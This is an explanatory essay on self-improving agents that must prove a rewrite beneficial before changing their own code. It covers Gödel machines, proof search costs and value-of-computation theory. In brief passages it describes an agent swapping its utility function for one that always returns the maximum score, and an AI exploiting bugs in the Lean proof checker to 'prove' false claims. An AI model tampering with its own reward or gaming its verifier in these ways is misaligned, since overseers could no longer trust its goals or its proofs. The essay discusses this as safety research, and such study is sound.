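# When proof search costs more than acting for self-improving agents

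## What does it mean for an agent to need a proof before it changes itself?

A self-improving agent is a computer program that pursues a goal and can rewrite its own code to pursue it better. Some designs permit a rewrite only after the agent has found a mathematical proof that the rewrite is an improvement. The best known is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in *Gödel Machines* (2003). Searching for a proof takes time and computing power, and the agent may miss opportunities to act while it searches. Decision theory addresses how much searching is worthwhile, but the answer depends on facts from mathematical logic about which proofs exist and how hard they are to find.

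### Agents that can change their own program

An agent repeatedly takes in observations and picks actions. Its utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The agent's program is the code that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. Two chess-playing agents can have the same utility function (win) and play very differently because their programs differ.

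Self-modification is a change an agent makes to its own program, including the parts that decide on further changes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple formal model of it. At each time step, the agent both acts in the world, for example by making a chess move, and chooses the policy that will pick its next action. A policy is a rule that maps histories to actions. An agent that doesn't modify itself picks its current policy again. In this model, the agent can therefore weigh rewriting its own code by expected utility, like any other action. But a bad choice of policy has wider effects than a bad chess move, because it affects all later moves and all later choices of policy.

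Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. If the agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, making the replacement is its best option. But the replacement is very bad by its original utility function, because its future self would no longer have any reason to win. They proved that an ideal optimizer makes only harmless changes to itself if it foresees how a change will alter its later behaviour and judges the result by its current utility function. "Worse off by its own standard" therefore means worse according to the utility function the agent has before the change.

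Ordinary learning mostly falls outside the definition. A program that updates a table of estimated action values as it plays still follows one fixed rule for turning its whole history into actions. But the line is not sharp. In the online discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), one commenter objected that any agent that takes in information is constantly modifying itself. Another replied that a computer's memory can change all the time while its table of rules stays the same. A third said that a fixed table of rules can run a second program that rewrites itself. A proof requirement matters most for changes that can affect the part of the agent that judges later changes.

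### Finding a proof and checking one

A proof gate is a rule that forbids an agent from modifying itself until it has a formal proof that the modification meets a stated condition. The proof is written in a formal system, which consists of a precise language, axioms and rules of inference. It is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. In a Gödel machine, the axioms describe the hardware, the agent's initial program, its utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. The claim "this rewrite will raise expected utility" can then be written as a formal statement, which could be the last line of a proof.

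Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Checking only requires confirming that each line follows, which Schmidhuber notes can go very quickly. The space to search for a proof is enormous. With an alphabet of 20 symbols there are about 10⁶⁵ strings of length 50, and 50 symbols is a very short proof. Clever searchers skip nearly all of these strings, but finding a proof is still harder than checking it. The same contrast appears outside logic. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from their product is so hard that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, nobody could be expected to factor some numbers of about 400 digits with the methods and machines available.

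The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a recent and rather extreme example of a proof that took longer to find than to check. Bernhard Riemann posed the conjecture in 1859. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the months of repeated, expert-guided work that led to it. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a check of all 175,187 files had finished without errors by the next day. The search took 167 years, or months counting only the last attempt, and the check took about a day.

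Nobody has proved that searching for a solution must be harder than checking one. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It was still open when Aaronson (2026) called it the "Final Boss" of mathematics in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* as a long-standing warm-up for P versus NP.

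Decades earlier, in the letter *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, the logician Kurt Gödel (1956) considered a machine that determines whether a formula has a proof of length n, and asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², machines could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. One would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought would be pointless. This gives a rule for ending a search, which is to look for proofs up to a fixed length and then give up. Gödel thought such slow growth entirely possible, but the standard conjecture today is that it is impossible. If the conjecture is right, the rule is of little use, because the agent would run out of time long before it reached an n large enough to justify giving up.

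A search can also fail because no proof exists. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it leaves some true statements unproved. This can happen with ordinary improvements. Suppose an agent's current program would run forever on some task, while a candidate replacement would finish it. To prove the replacement better, the agent has to prove that the current program never stops, and no sound formal system can prove this for every program that never stops. Other improvements have proofs, but they are too long for an agent with limited time and memory to find. An agent that has searched for an hour and found nothing cannot in general tell whether the proof is two minutes away, a billion years away, or nonexistent.

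### Why demand a proof at all

The argument for requiring a proof is that an agent can pass its mistakes on to later versions. If it makes a mistake in the code that evaluates changes, the next version uses that faulty code to evaluate further changes, and so does any version it approves.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows how quickly self-modification can harm an agent that chooses slightly imperfectly. The agent's every choice comes within a small amount ε of the best available, and it discounts the future by a factor γ per step. After t steps of possible self-modification, the value it stands to lose from then on can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1−γ), which is all the value it could collect. The loss can grow this way because discounting makes distant harm look small today, so a rewrite that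 does great damage later can still pass as nearly optimal now. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the maximum is 10, and the worst-case loss reaches it by step 67. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a utility function that is off by the same 0.01 loses at most 0.2, however long it runs.

These are worst cases. In the model, the agent can also make any change at any time, and no humans can correct it. Still, the contrast helps the case for requiring proofs, because a wrong axiom seems closer to a wrong belief than to a careless choice, and wrong beliefs do not compound in this model.

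Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argued that each self-modification should not add a new, independent risk of catastrophe. If every rewrite passes tests that leave an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that none of 100 rewrites is fatal is about 37 percent. A proof adds no such risk at each step, provided its axioms are true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concluded that statistical testing does not suit changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents the agent's goals. They suggested only that something like proof may be right for some kinds of self-modification at some stages, not that a realistic AI would work by proof throughout.

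The agent has to trust its proof checker as well as its axioms. Aaronson points out that bugs in Lean's core have in the past let through proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses to "prove" something false. Because every change depends on the same checker, a single exploit could let any change through, which is a different problem from a small risk added at each step.

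### What the gate costs

Searching for a proof takes time and computing power, and the agent can miss opportunities while it searches. In Schmidhuber's example, it is eight in the evening, the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at half past. The agent has no time to work out the best route in every detail, and it will go hungry if it does not set off. He argues that a small, urgent rewrite ("go to the shop now") should be easy to prove useful, with the details left for later. That may well be right in this case, but if the proof took forty minutes, the shops would close before the agent finished it.

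A gate can also permanently reject good changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no automatic gate that always reaches a verdict can both reject every non-improvement and accept every real improvement. Their proof builds a candidate program that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the candidate's own code. The candidate then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. A gate can trivially reject every non-improvement by rejecting everything. A proof gate does better than that, but Moser and colleagues show that it must still miss infinitely many real improvements. The result does not establish how many of those an actual agent would encounter, or how much they would have been worth.

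*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes the same tension over a long run of changes, where either unsafe modifications accumulate or the system stops improving. Current systems that edit their own code mostly accept the first risk. They keep edits that raise benchmark scores and, as *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) notes, do not require proofs.

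### Thinking, proving and waiting

Three situations are easy to confuse but require very different amounts of work. The first is thinking before an ordinary action, as when a chess program looks a few moves further ahead before it plays. The program needs no proof, and if time runs short it can play the best move it has found so far.

The proof requirement restricts only how an agent rewrites itself. The agent can keep acting under its existing program while it searches for a proof. In the Gödel machine, for example, the initial code includes a routine that interacts with the environment from the start. The agent still loses some processor time to the search, and it may run the old program for longer than it would without the requirement.

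Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI(t,l) must search all proofs up to some length L before it takes its first action. According to Schmidhuber, this initial search takes time on the order of L × 2ᴸ. For L = 100, that is roughly 10³² steps, or about four million years on a machine that does a billion billion steps per second. The complaint that an agent that requires proofs would never get anything done is therefore fair against AIXI(t,l), but much less fair against an agent that needs a proof only before it rewrites itself.

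The harm from waiting depends on the default action, which is what the agent does if deliberation ends without a justified alternative. Under a proof gate, the default is usually to keep running the current program. Schmidhuber describes a robot that burns a litre of fuel an hour and has to find hidden depots to refuel. Suppose we add that its tank holds one litre. If its current routine finds a depot every fifty minutes, it has time for a long search for a proof that another routine is better. If the current routine takes seventy minutes, the robot will run out of fuel first, so an unproved change with a decent chance of working is the better choice.

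It also matters whether the agent can reverse the change, meaning that it can later restore its old program without losing much. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm relied on reversibility. It let a learner modify itself without proof, and from time to time it undid the modifications that had not led to faster gains in reward. The harm from a mistake is then roughly limited to what the agent loses before the undo, so a proof is much less useful. But keeping the old code is not enough. The chess agent that has set its own score to the maximum may have a perfect backup and no reason to restore it, because the change affected the part of the agent that would make that decision. The case for proof is strongest for changes like this one. Waiting can also be irreversible, as it is for the agent that reaches the supermarket after it has closed.

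An agent makes object-level decisions about how to act in the world, such as whether to walk to the shop. It also makes meta-level decisions about which computations to run and when to stop, such as whether to spend another minute planning the route, and making these decisions takes time too. A proof gate determines when an agent may rewrite itself, but by itself it doesn't determine how long the agent should keep looking for a proof that may not exist. This leaves open when the gate makes the agent worse off, by its own utility function, than a looser rule would, and what rule should end the search.

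## How does a Gödel machine decide when to stop searching and rewrite itself?

A Gödel machine stops searching and rewrites itself when it has proved that switching to a new program now will bring more utility than continuing to run and search. It has no other rule for ending the search. If it finds no such proof, the search continues for as long as the machine runs, because even stopping the search would change the program and need its own proof.

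### The parts of the machine

Schmidhuber describes a computer that runs for T time steps, where T may be unknown. At step t, its memory holds a string s(t), which includes the program p, and the outside world is in state Env(t). The initial program, p(1), contains a problem solver, e(1), and a proof searcher. The solver can be any ordinary learning algorithm. It reads inputs and chooses actions from the first step, while the searcher runs alongside it on the same processor.

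The utility function is the expected total reward from the present to the end of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and the expectation depends on the current state of the memory and the world. The formula has no separate penalty for searching, but the machine loses whatever reward it fails to collect while it searches. The designers can also deduct reward for each instruction.

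The searcher starts from axioms that the designers supply. The hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory, for example that the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere. The reward axioms give the value of inputs and the cost of actions. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The environment axioms state what the designers know about the world, which may be only that some computable probability distribution produces the inputs. Further axioms cover arithmetic, probability, the utility function and the initial contents of memory, including p(1) itself. A program can contain a full description of itself because it can include a routine that prints its own text.

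The searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and these write the proofs. A proof technique can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or delete lines to free up memory. It has no instruction for adding an arbitrary line, so it can't produce an invalid proof, and checking is trivial. It can also add an observation to the proof as a theorem, such as the fact that four bits of memory were 1001 at step 7,775,555. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs. It also means that proofs can use the machine's recent observations of its surroundings, such as an empty fridge.

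A proof technique can also store a candidate program, switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite. In Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, switchprog can overwrite everything in memory, including the proof searcher, except the parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the inputs. Only an instruction called check() can start switchprog.

### The target theorem and its time stamp

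The instruction check() looks at the last line of the current proof and tests whether it has this form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ]

The switchbit is one bit of memory that starts at 0. Setting it to 1 commits the machine to running switchprog. The symbol ⊕ means "the same state, except that the switchbit has the given value". The left side is the expected utility if the machine switches at time t₁, and the right side is the expected utility if it continues with its current program, which would keep acting and searching for other rewrites.

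If the last line has the right form, check() next tests whether enough time remains to set the switchbit before t₁. If so, it sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed, and transfers control to switchprog. If not, it exits and the search resumes.

Suppose a proof technique starts at step 1,000,000. It needs 1,000 steps to write its proof and allows 500 more for checking, so it sets t₁ to 1,001,500. But the solver is using every other step, so the proof is not finished until step 1,002,000. The theorem is still true, but it is about switching 500 steps earlier and doesn't show that switching at step 1,002,000 is also better than carrying on. For this reason, check() refuses late theorems. The technique has to try again with a later t₁, but if it sets t₁ later than necessary, it delays the switch for no benefit.

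The machine can prove the inequality without knowing how large either side is. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that makes one subroutine of the proof searcher run twice as fast and leaves everything else the same. It may be easy to prove that the gain over the machine's lifetime exceeds the short time needed to install the change. It is much harder to prove that replacing the entire program is better, because the proof needs an upper limit on what the old program would have achieved with all its possible future improvements.

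### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to rule out the risk that a machine settles for a mediocre improvement by taking the first one it can prove. The theorem applies to any utility function that can be written in the formal system, provided the system is consistent. Under these conditions, whenever the machine executes a switchprog because it has proved a target theorem, starting that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one later.

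At t₁ the machine can either execute the present switchprog or keep searching. The utility of searching already reflects every other switchprog that the searcher might later find and execute. If waiting for one of them were better, the target theorem for the present switchprog would be false, and the searcher couldn't have proved it.

For example, suppose rewrite A is worth 100 if the machine makes it now. If the machine keeps searching, it will find rewrite B, and waiting for B is worth 140 after subtracting the reward lost in the meantime. The right side of the inequality is then at least 140, so the target theorem for A is false and the machine does not make rewrite A. Now suppose the searcher is so slow that it would find B only after the machine's lifetime had ended. B then adds nothing to the right side, and the target theorem for A can be true. So "globally optimal" means better than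 anything the present searcher would go on to find, and a rewrite can meet that standard more easily when the searcher is poor. Schmidhuber notes that the optimality is relative to the initial proof searcher the designers choose.

The consistency assumption is also a bit too weak. Consistent axioms never prove both a statement and its opposite, but they can still be wrong about the world. If an environment axiom wrongly describes a cliff as a ramp, the machine can prove without contradiction that it should drive over the cliff. The argument requires the target theorem to be true, so the axioms must be true as well.

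The target theorem also accounts for later rewrites, although it mentions only one switch. Schmidhuber argues that the left side of the inequality covers the rest of the machine's life, so it includes any later changes the new program would make, even ones that would ruin it. He describes this as collapsing all the levels of self-improvement (improving the program, improving the part that improves it, and so on) into one. The machine also can't simply adopt a new utility function that promises huge rewards, because it has to prove that the change is good by the old one.

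In a relaxed version of the target theorem, Schmidhuber replaces ">" with "≥". The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse, and the corresponding optimality theorem guarantees that switching is at least as good as waiting. This makes some rewrites easier to justify, but it also allows rewrites that bring no improvement.

### How the initial search works

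The designers can choose any initial proof searcher. Schmidhuber's choice, Bias-Optimal Proof Search, adapts a general search method by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. It gives each proof technique w a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter techniques. If the language has K instructions and w is l instructions long, P(w) can be K⁻ˡ. The search runs in phases i = 1, 2, 3, and so on. In phase i, it runs each technique with P(w) of at least 2⁻ⁱ until the technique halts, makes an error or has used 2ⁱP(w) steps. It then erases the technique's temporary work and moves on to the next.

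A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5. Its budget and the length of the phase both double each time, so it always gets at most about an eighth of the time. If a technique w needs f(k) steps to prove a theorem of difficulty k, it will finish once its budget reaches f(k). By then the whole search will have taken on the order of f(k)/P(w) steps, where P(w) is the technique's probability.

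Since P(w) doesn't depend on k, Schmidhuber writes this bound as O(f(k)), which leaves out constant factors. If harder theorems make the best technique take ten times as long, the search also takes about ten times as long. But the constant factor, 1/P(w), can be enormous.

Suppose the language has 8 instructions and the technique needs 1,024 steps, which take about a microsecond at a billion steps per second. The table gives the longest the search could take to find the proof if it had the whole processor and erasing took no time.

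| Length of the technique | P(w) | Steps, at most | Time, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 instructions | 2⁻¹⁵ | 2²⁶ | 0.07 seconds |
| 10 instructions | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁴¹ | 37 minutes |
| 15 instructions | 2⁻⁴⁵ | 2⁵⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 20 instructions | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁷¹ | 75,000 years |

Schmidhuber criticises Levin's search and Hutter's related designs, HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l), for hidden constants that are typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In a language where each extra instruction multiplies the search time by eight, a proof technique of about 1,100 instructions, which is a short program, would be enough to produce a constant of that size.

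Schmidhuber's answer is that a Gödel machine, unlike those designs, can rewrite its own searcher, so the constant may no longer matter once the machine has made a useful rewrite "after some initial fraction" of its life. But the machine has to find that first rewrite with the original searcher, at the original speed. An extension that Schmidhuber calls the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver spends half of the search time on techniques that build on earlier successful ones. This can make the second proof much faster to find, but it doesn't help with the first. The designers can speed up the first by adding useful theorems as extra axioms, so that the machine doesn't have to prove them. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems these should be.

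### Shops, levers and sharing the processor

Schmidhuber's main example of a rewrite under time pressure is an empty fridge with the shops closing in half an hour. He uses the relaxed target theorem and assumes that the agent's existing policy doesn't already include an evening trip to the supermarket. The rewrite adds only that trip, and he expects the proof to be easy because it is only about the near future.

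The initial search orders techniques by their probability and running time, regardless of when the shops close. Such a proof would probably be short, but if the search began at eight o'clock and the right technique was 10 instructions long, the proof could come as late as 8.37pm, according to the table.

Starting earlier doesn't necessarily help, because the proof depends on an observation available only that evening, and the search runs each technique once per phase. After a year of searching at a billion steps per second, the machine could be in a phase that lasts about 200 days. The 10-instruction technique runs once in that phase, for at most 17 milliseconds, and is unlikely to run during the half hour when it would be useful. Schmidhuber's bound doesn't cover this case, because it holds only if the technique works equally well whenever it runs. The time stamp doesn't help either, because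 it accounts for the delay between starting a particular proof and acting on it, which may be microseconds, but not for the wait before the search reaches that proof.

The agent would do better to prove a general rule in advance, such as "go to the shop whenever the fridge is empty and closing time is near". It could search for that proof at any time. This works for emergencies the agent can foresee.

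In Schmidhuber's lever example, the machine gets the highest possible reward by pressing a lever over and over. Its initial solver, AIXI(t,l), earns nothing during its long setup, and the axioms allow a short proof that it is better to break off the setup and start pressing. The proof is easy because it is known in advance that no program can do better than constant pressing, and every step of delay loses a press. Most environments don't have such a convenient upper limit on what further search could achieve.

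A Gödel machine can also stop searching permanently. Schmidhuber remarks that if the best strategy is to repeat one action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

A less drastic option is to change how the processor divides its time between acting and searching. Schmidhuber lists this among the simplest rewrites, but although the code would be simple, the proof that it helps might not be. Suppose a rewrite would cut the searcher's share from half of the processor's time to a tenth. The solver would run faster, but future improvements would arrive later or not at all. To prove that the trade is worthwhile, the machine needs an upper limit on the value of improvements it hasn't found yet. In the lever environment that limit is zero. In a complicated environment, the machine may be unable to prove that the search is a waste, and so may keep giving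 it half of the time.

The same utility function can favour spending years on an improvement. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year lifetime might prove that it should spend 10 years building faster hardware. If it received no reward while building, it would need about 11 percent more reward per year in the remaining 90 to break even. The calculation is easy once the machine has proved how much faster the hardware will be.

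### What the theorem leaves out

The Global Optimality Theorem applies only once the machine has found a proof. It would hold for a machine that never found a proof and never rewrote itself, because it would never make a bad switch. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the search leading to a proof was worth the resources it used.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours to run. Its initial solver earns 1 unit of reward per hour with the whole processor, or 0.5 when the proof searcher uses half of it. After 600 hours, the searcher finds a program that earns 1.2 units per hour and does no further searching, and nothing better is within reach. Switching earns 480 units over the remaining 400 hours, while continuing at the old rate would earn 200. The target theorem is true, and the rewrite is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense. But the machine earns 300 + 480 = 780 units in total, and it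 would have earned 1,000 if it had never searched. Searching increases the total reward only if the proof arrives within about 286 hours. If it never arrives, the machine ends with 500 units.

A Gödel machine could prove early on that it should stop searching, since a rewrite that deletes the proof searcher is a candidate like any other. But it would have to find that proof by the same search, and the proof would have to show that whatever the search might still find is not worth the wait. The designers must decide whether to include a proof searcher in the first place, and the theorem does not help them decide.

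In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), Schmidhuber accepts that a realistic machine can't benefit from improvements that it can't prove useful within its limits of time and memory, and that for some environments and utility functions it can never prove a target theorem. His main reply is that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". This would be persuasive if humans also insisted on proof, but they replace one program with another because it did better in tests, and they act without proof in everyday life. Schmidhuber suggests that humans may themselves be probabilistic Gödel machines whose formal system handles uncertainty in an unusual way, though he adds that we don't know.

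A Gödel machine can use formal proof even in an uncertain world, because it needs to prove only that a rewrite raises expected reward, and the axioms of probability allow for that. The lecture *Gödel Machine*, published by Serious Science, points out that machine learning researchers routinely prove theorems about expected rewards in random environments. The machine still needs axioms that give useful information about its environment.

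Another objection is that automated theorem proving is very hard. Schmidhuber answers that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, already depend heavily on computers, and that hard proofs are hard for humans too. But a Gödel machine has to prove things about its own running program and a changing environment, often before a deadline, while a mathematical conjecture stays the same however long the proof takes.

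Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) argue in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. Before the first rewrite, the searcher uses a fixed share of the processing time, perhaps 50 percent, which they say one can make up for by running everything on a machine that is twice as fast. But the faster machine could also run the original program alone. In the example above, it would earn 2,000 units without the searcher and 1,000 with a searcher that never finds anything. Their argument works better where extra speed has little value, as for a robot that spends most of its time waiting for its motors, because the search then uses processor time that the solver didn't need.

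### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber knew of no full implementation of a Gödel machine when they wrote their paper. While trying to build one, they found three problems with the original specification. The utility function sums rewards over future time steps, which is awkward to program. The target theorem mentions the switchbit but not the switchprog that the bit should trigger. And it is not obvious how the machine's memory should represent the environment, its probabilities, the lifetime and the rewards.

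They solved these problems with continuations, a device from programming language theory. A continuation is an explicit description of what a program is going to do next. The revised target theorem compares two of them, both starting from an expected future state s:

u(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u(s, {run the scheduler})

The scheduler alternates between the solver and the searcher, so the right side again represents carrying on as before. The machine evaluates both sides with its current utility function, even if switchprog would install a new one.

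Their paper also describes a way to test each candidate within a time limit. The machine generates a switchprog and picks a switching time t at least as far ahead as it expects the evaluation to take. It then runs both continuations on a copy of its state. If it establishes the inequality before t, it waits until t and then switches. If the inequality is false or time runs out, it drops the candidate and generates another. This keeps the machine from using its whole lifetime on one candidate, but it doesn't limit how many candidates the machine tries.

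By then they had built a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) and a language whose programs can inspect and change themselves while running. They presented this as a platform for a Gödel machine, but the full machine was still an "ongoing effort". They returned to the subject in "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation", a chapter of Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012).

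In the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink described progress on the system, now named Sleight. It divided its operation into tiny blocks and could interrupt itself between any two of them, which gave it about 50 million chances per second to inspect its own state on an ordinary desktop computer. A process running on Sleight could easily cripple itself, but it couldn't crash the virtual machine. Steunebrink considered the problem of letting a system inspect itself at any time to be solved.

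The part that would decide when to rewrite was not finished. Steunebrink was still working on how to describe Sleight's operation within a program that Sleight itself runs. He thought Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, might cause difficulties. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle code that is running while they reason about it, that contains the prover itself, and that has limited time and memory. Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview reports any rewrite that the system made because it had proved a target theorem, so they provide no measurements of how long the search takes in practice.

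Steunebrink was "not too optimistic" about programming a Gödel machine, starting it and waiting for results. He thought that self-improving systems might need regular tests and corrections, as children do, and was then designing such a system. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, improves coding agents by letting them modify themselves. *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision*, an article in The Decoder, describes it as a step toward a true Gödel machine but not yet an example of one.

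## How much is one more step of thinking worth?

A step of thinking is worth the average improvement it brings to the agent's eventual decision, minus the value of the time and computation it uses. An agent that knew this number would know when to give up on a proof. The number is fairly easy to estimate when every step brings a small gain, but harder when the whole gain comes with the last step, as often happens in a proof search.

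### From buying information to buying computation

In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard asked how much a decision-maker should pay for a piece of information. Suppose an agent can go to a small shop, which is worth 0.5, or to a supermarket, which is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if it is closed. The agent thinks open and closed are equally likely, so either trip has an expected value of 0.5. If it phones the supermarket first, it can go there if it is open and to the small shop if it is closed, which raises the expected value to 0.75. The call is therefore worth 0.25. Because the call removes all the uncertainty, this is the value of perfect information, the most that any information could be worth here. If the small shop were worth 1, the call would be worth nothing, because the agent would go there whatever the answer.

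Computation can change a decision in the same way, even though it adds no new facts from outside. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), James Matheson used Howard's idea in 1968 to put a value on computation, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the same idea to control search in chess. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that choose optimally what to compute before they act.

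In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013, first presented in 1987), Horvitz proposed weighing the benefits of more computation against the costs of acting on a partial result. In *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (2013), Horvitz and Klein describe how the system Protos did this for decisions in emergency and intensive care. Protos gradually narrowed the range of a critical probability until the net value of further computation was no longer positive, then acted.

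Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), derived a formula for the value of one search step in a game. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the general version like this:

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | b′) ] − maxₐ E(U(a) | b) − cost(c)

VOC is the value of computation, c is a possible computation, b is what the agent believes now, and b′ is what it will believe after running c. The first term is the expected utility of the action that will look best after running c, averaged over the possible results of c. The second is the expected utility of the action that looks best now. If the phone call were a computation that reduced utility by 0.05, its value would be 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.2. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

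This formula treats c as the last computation before the agent acts. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use a broader definition that also counts the net benefit of whatever the agent computes after c, assuming that it continues optimally. The two definitions can give very different values. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, gives the example of a chess player who is running out of time and ignores a complicated move because she couldn't finish thinking it through.

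### The metalevel decision problem

Hay and colleagues treated the choice of computations as a separate decision problem. Each state lists the results of the computations so far. The agent can run another computation, which subtracts c from its utility, or stop and receive the expected utility of the action that looks best at that point. A policy's value is therefore the expected utility of the action it chooses, minus c times the average number of computations it runs.

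In their simplest example, the one-armed case, the agent chooses between an action of known value λ and an unfamiliar one that yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The unfamiliar action's success rate is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The agent can simulate that action as often as it likes before choosing. After s successes in n simulations, its estimate of the success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose λ is 0.5 and each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff.

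Their Theorem 5 limits the average number of computations an optimal agent runs to at most the value of perfect information divided by c. Here perfect information means knowing whether the unfamiliar action would succeed, which is worth 0.25, as in the supermarket example. The optimal policy therefore runs at most 0.25/0.01 = 25 simulations on average. The limit holds because the agent could always have stopped at once, so an optimal policy can't lose more by computing than it gains on average, and it can't gain more than perfect information would bring.

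Calculating the optimal policy requires looking ahead through every possible sequence of results. A common shortcut is the myopic rule, which stops as soon as no single further computation is expected to give a net gain. By Theorem 7, if the myopic rule continues, the optimal policy does too. In the example, the first simulation succeeds half of the time and raises the estimate to 2/3, so the agent would choose the unfamiliar action. Otherwise the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent would keep the familiar one. The expected utility therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.583. This gain of 0.083 exceeds the 0.01 deducted for the simulation, so the simulation is worth running even if the agent then stops, and the option of continuing can't make it less valuable.

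The optimal policy can continue even when the myopic rule stops. Suppose the first simulation succeeds. If the second also succeeds, the agent still prefers the unfamiliar action. If it fails, the estimate drops to 0.5 and the two actions are tied. The second simulation can't improve the choice by itself, so the myopic rule stops. But the agent could run a second simulation and then, only if it fails, a third to break the tie. On average, this plan gains 0.0167 from better choices and loses 0.0133 to running the simulations, so the optimal policy continues.

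Theorem 10 gives a hard limit for the one-armed case. The optimal policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, which is at most 1/(4c) − 3. With c = 0.01, the limit is 22, and with c = 0.001 it is 247. The proof uses the fact that each simulation moves the estimate less than earlier ones could. After n simulations, the next one can improve the choice by at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3) on average. Once that is no more than c, the myopic rule stops, and it would also stop in every state the agent could reach by continuing. In that situation the optimal policy stops too, by Theorem 9. (The paper cites Theorem 7 at this step, but Theorem 9 is the one the argument needs.)

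The limit also makes the optimal policy practical to calculate, because a computer has to consider only the combinations of successes and failures below the limit. The number of combinations grows with 1/c². If each simulation reduced the agent's utility by a millionth of a unit, the limit would be almost 250,000 simulations, and there would be tens of billions of combinations.

### An optimal policy with no fixed limit

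Hay and colleagues found a simple example in which an optimal agent can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. The familiar action again has a value of 0.5, but the success rate of the unfamiliar one is now either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so the evidence depends only on how far successes are ahead of failures.

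If each simulation reduces the agent's utility by 0.005, the best policy is to keep simulating until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. The agent stops after two simulations if they agree. With probability 4/9 they disagree, which returns the agent to its starting beliefs. (The paper gives this probability as 1/3.) Simulating was worthwhile at the start, so it is worthwhile again, since the utility already lost can't be recovered either way.

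The agent runs 3.6 simulations on average, but no fixed number is certain to be enough. After 16 simulations, it is still undecided with probability (4/9)⁸, or about 1 in 660. In that case it runs at least two more, which brings the total cost of simulation to at least 0.09, while knowing the true success rate from the start would have been worth only 0.083. The agent still stops with probability one, as Theorem 5 requires.

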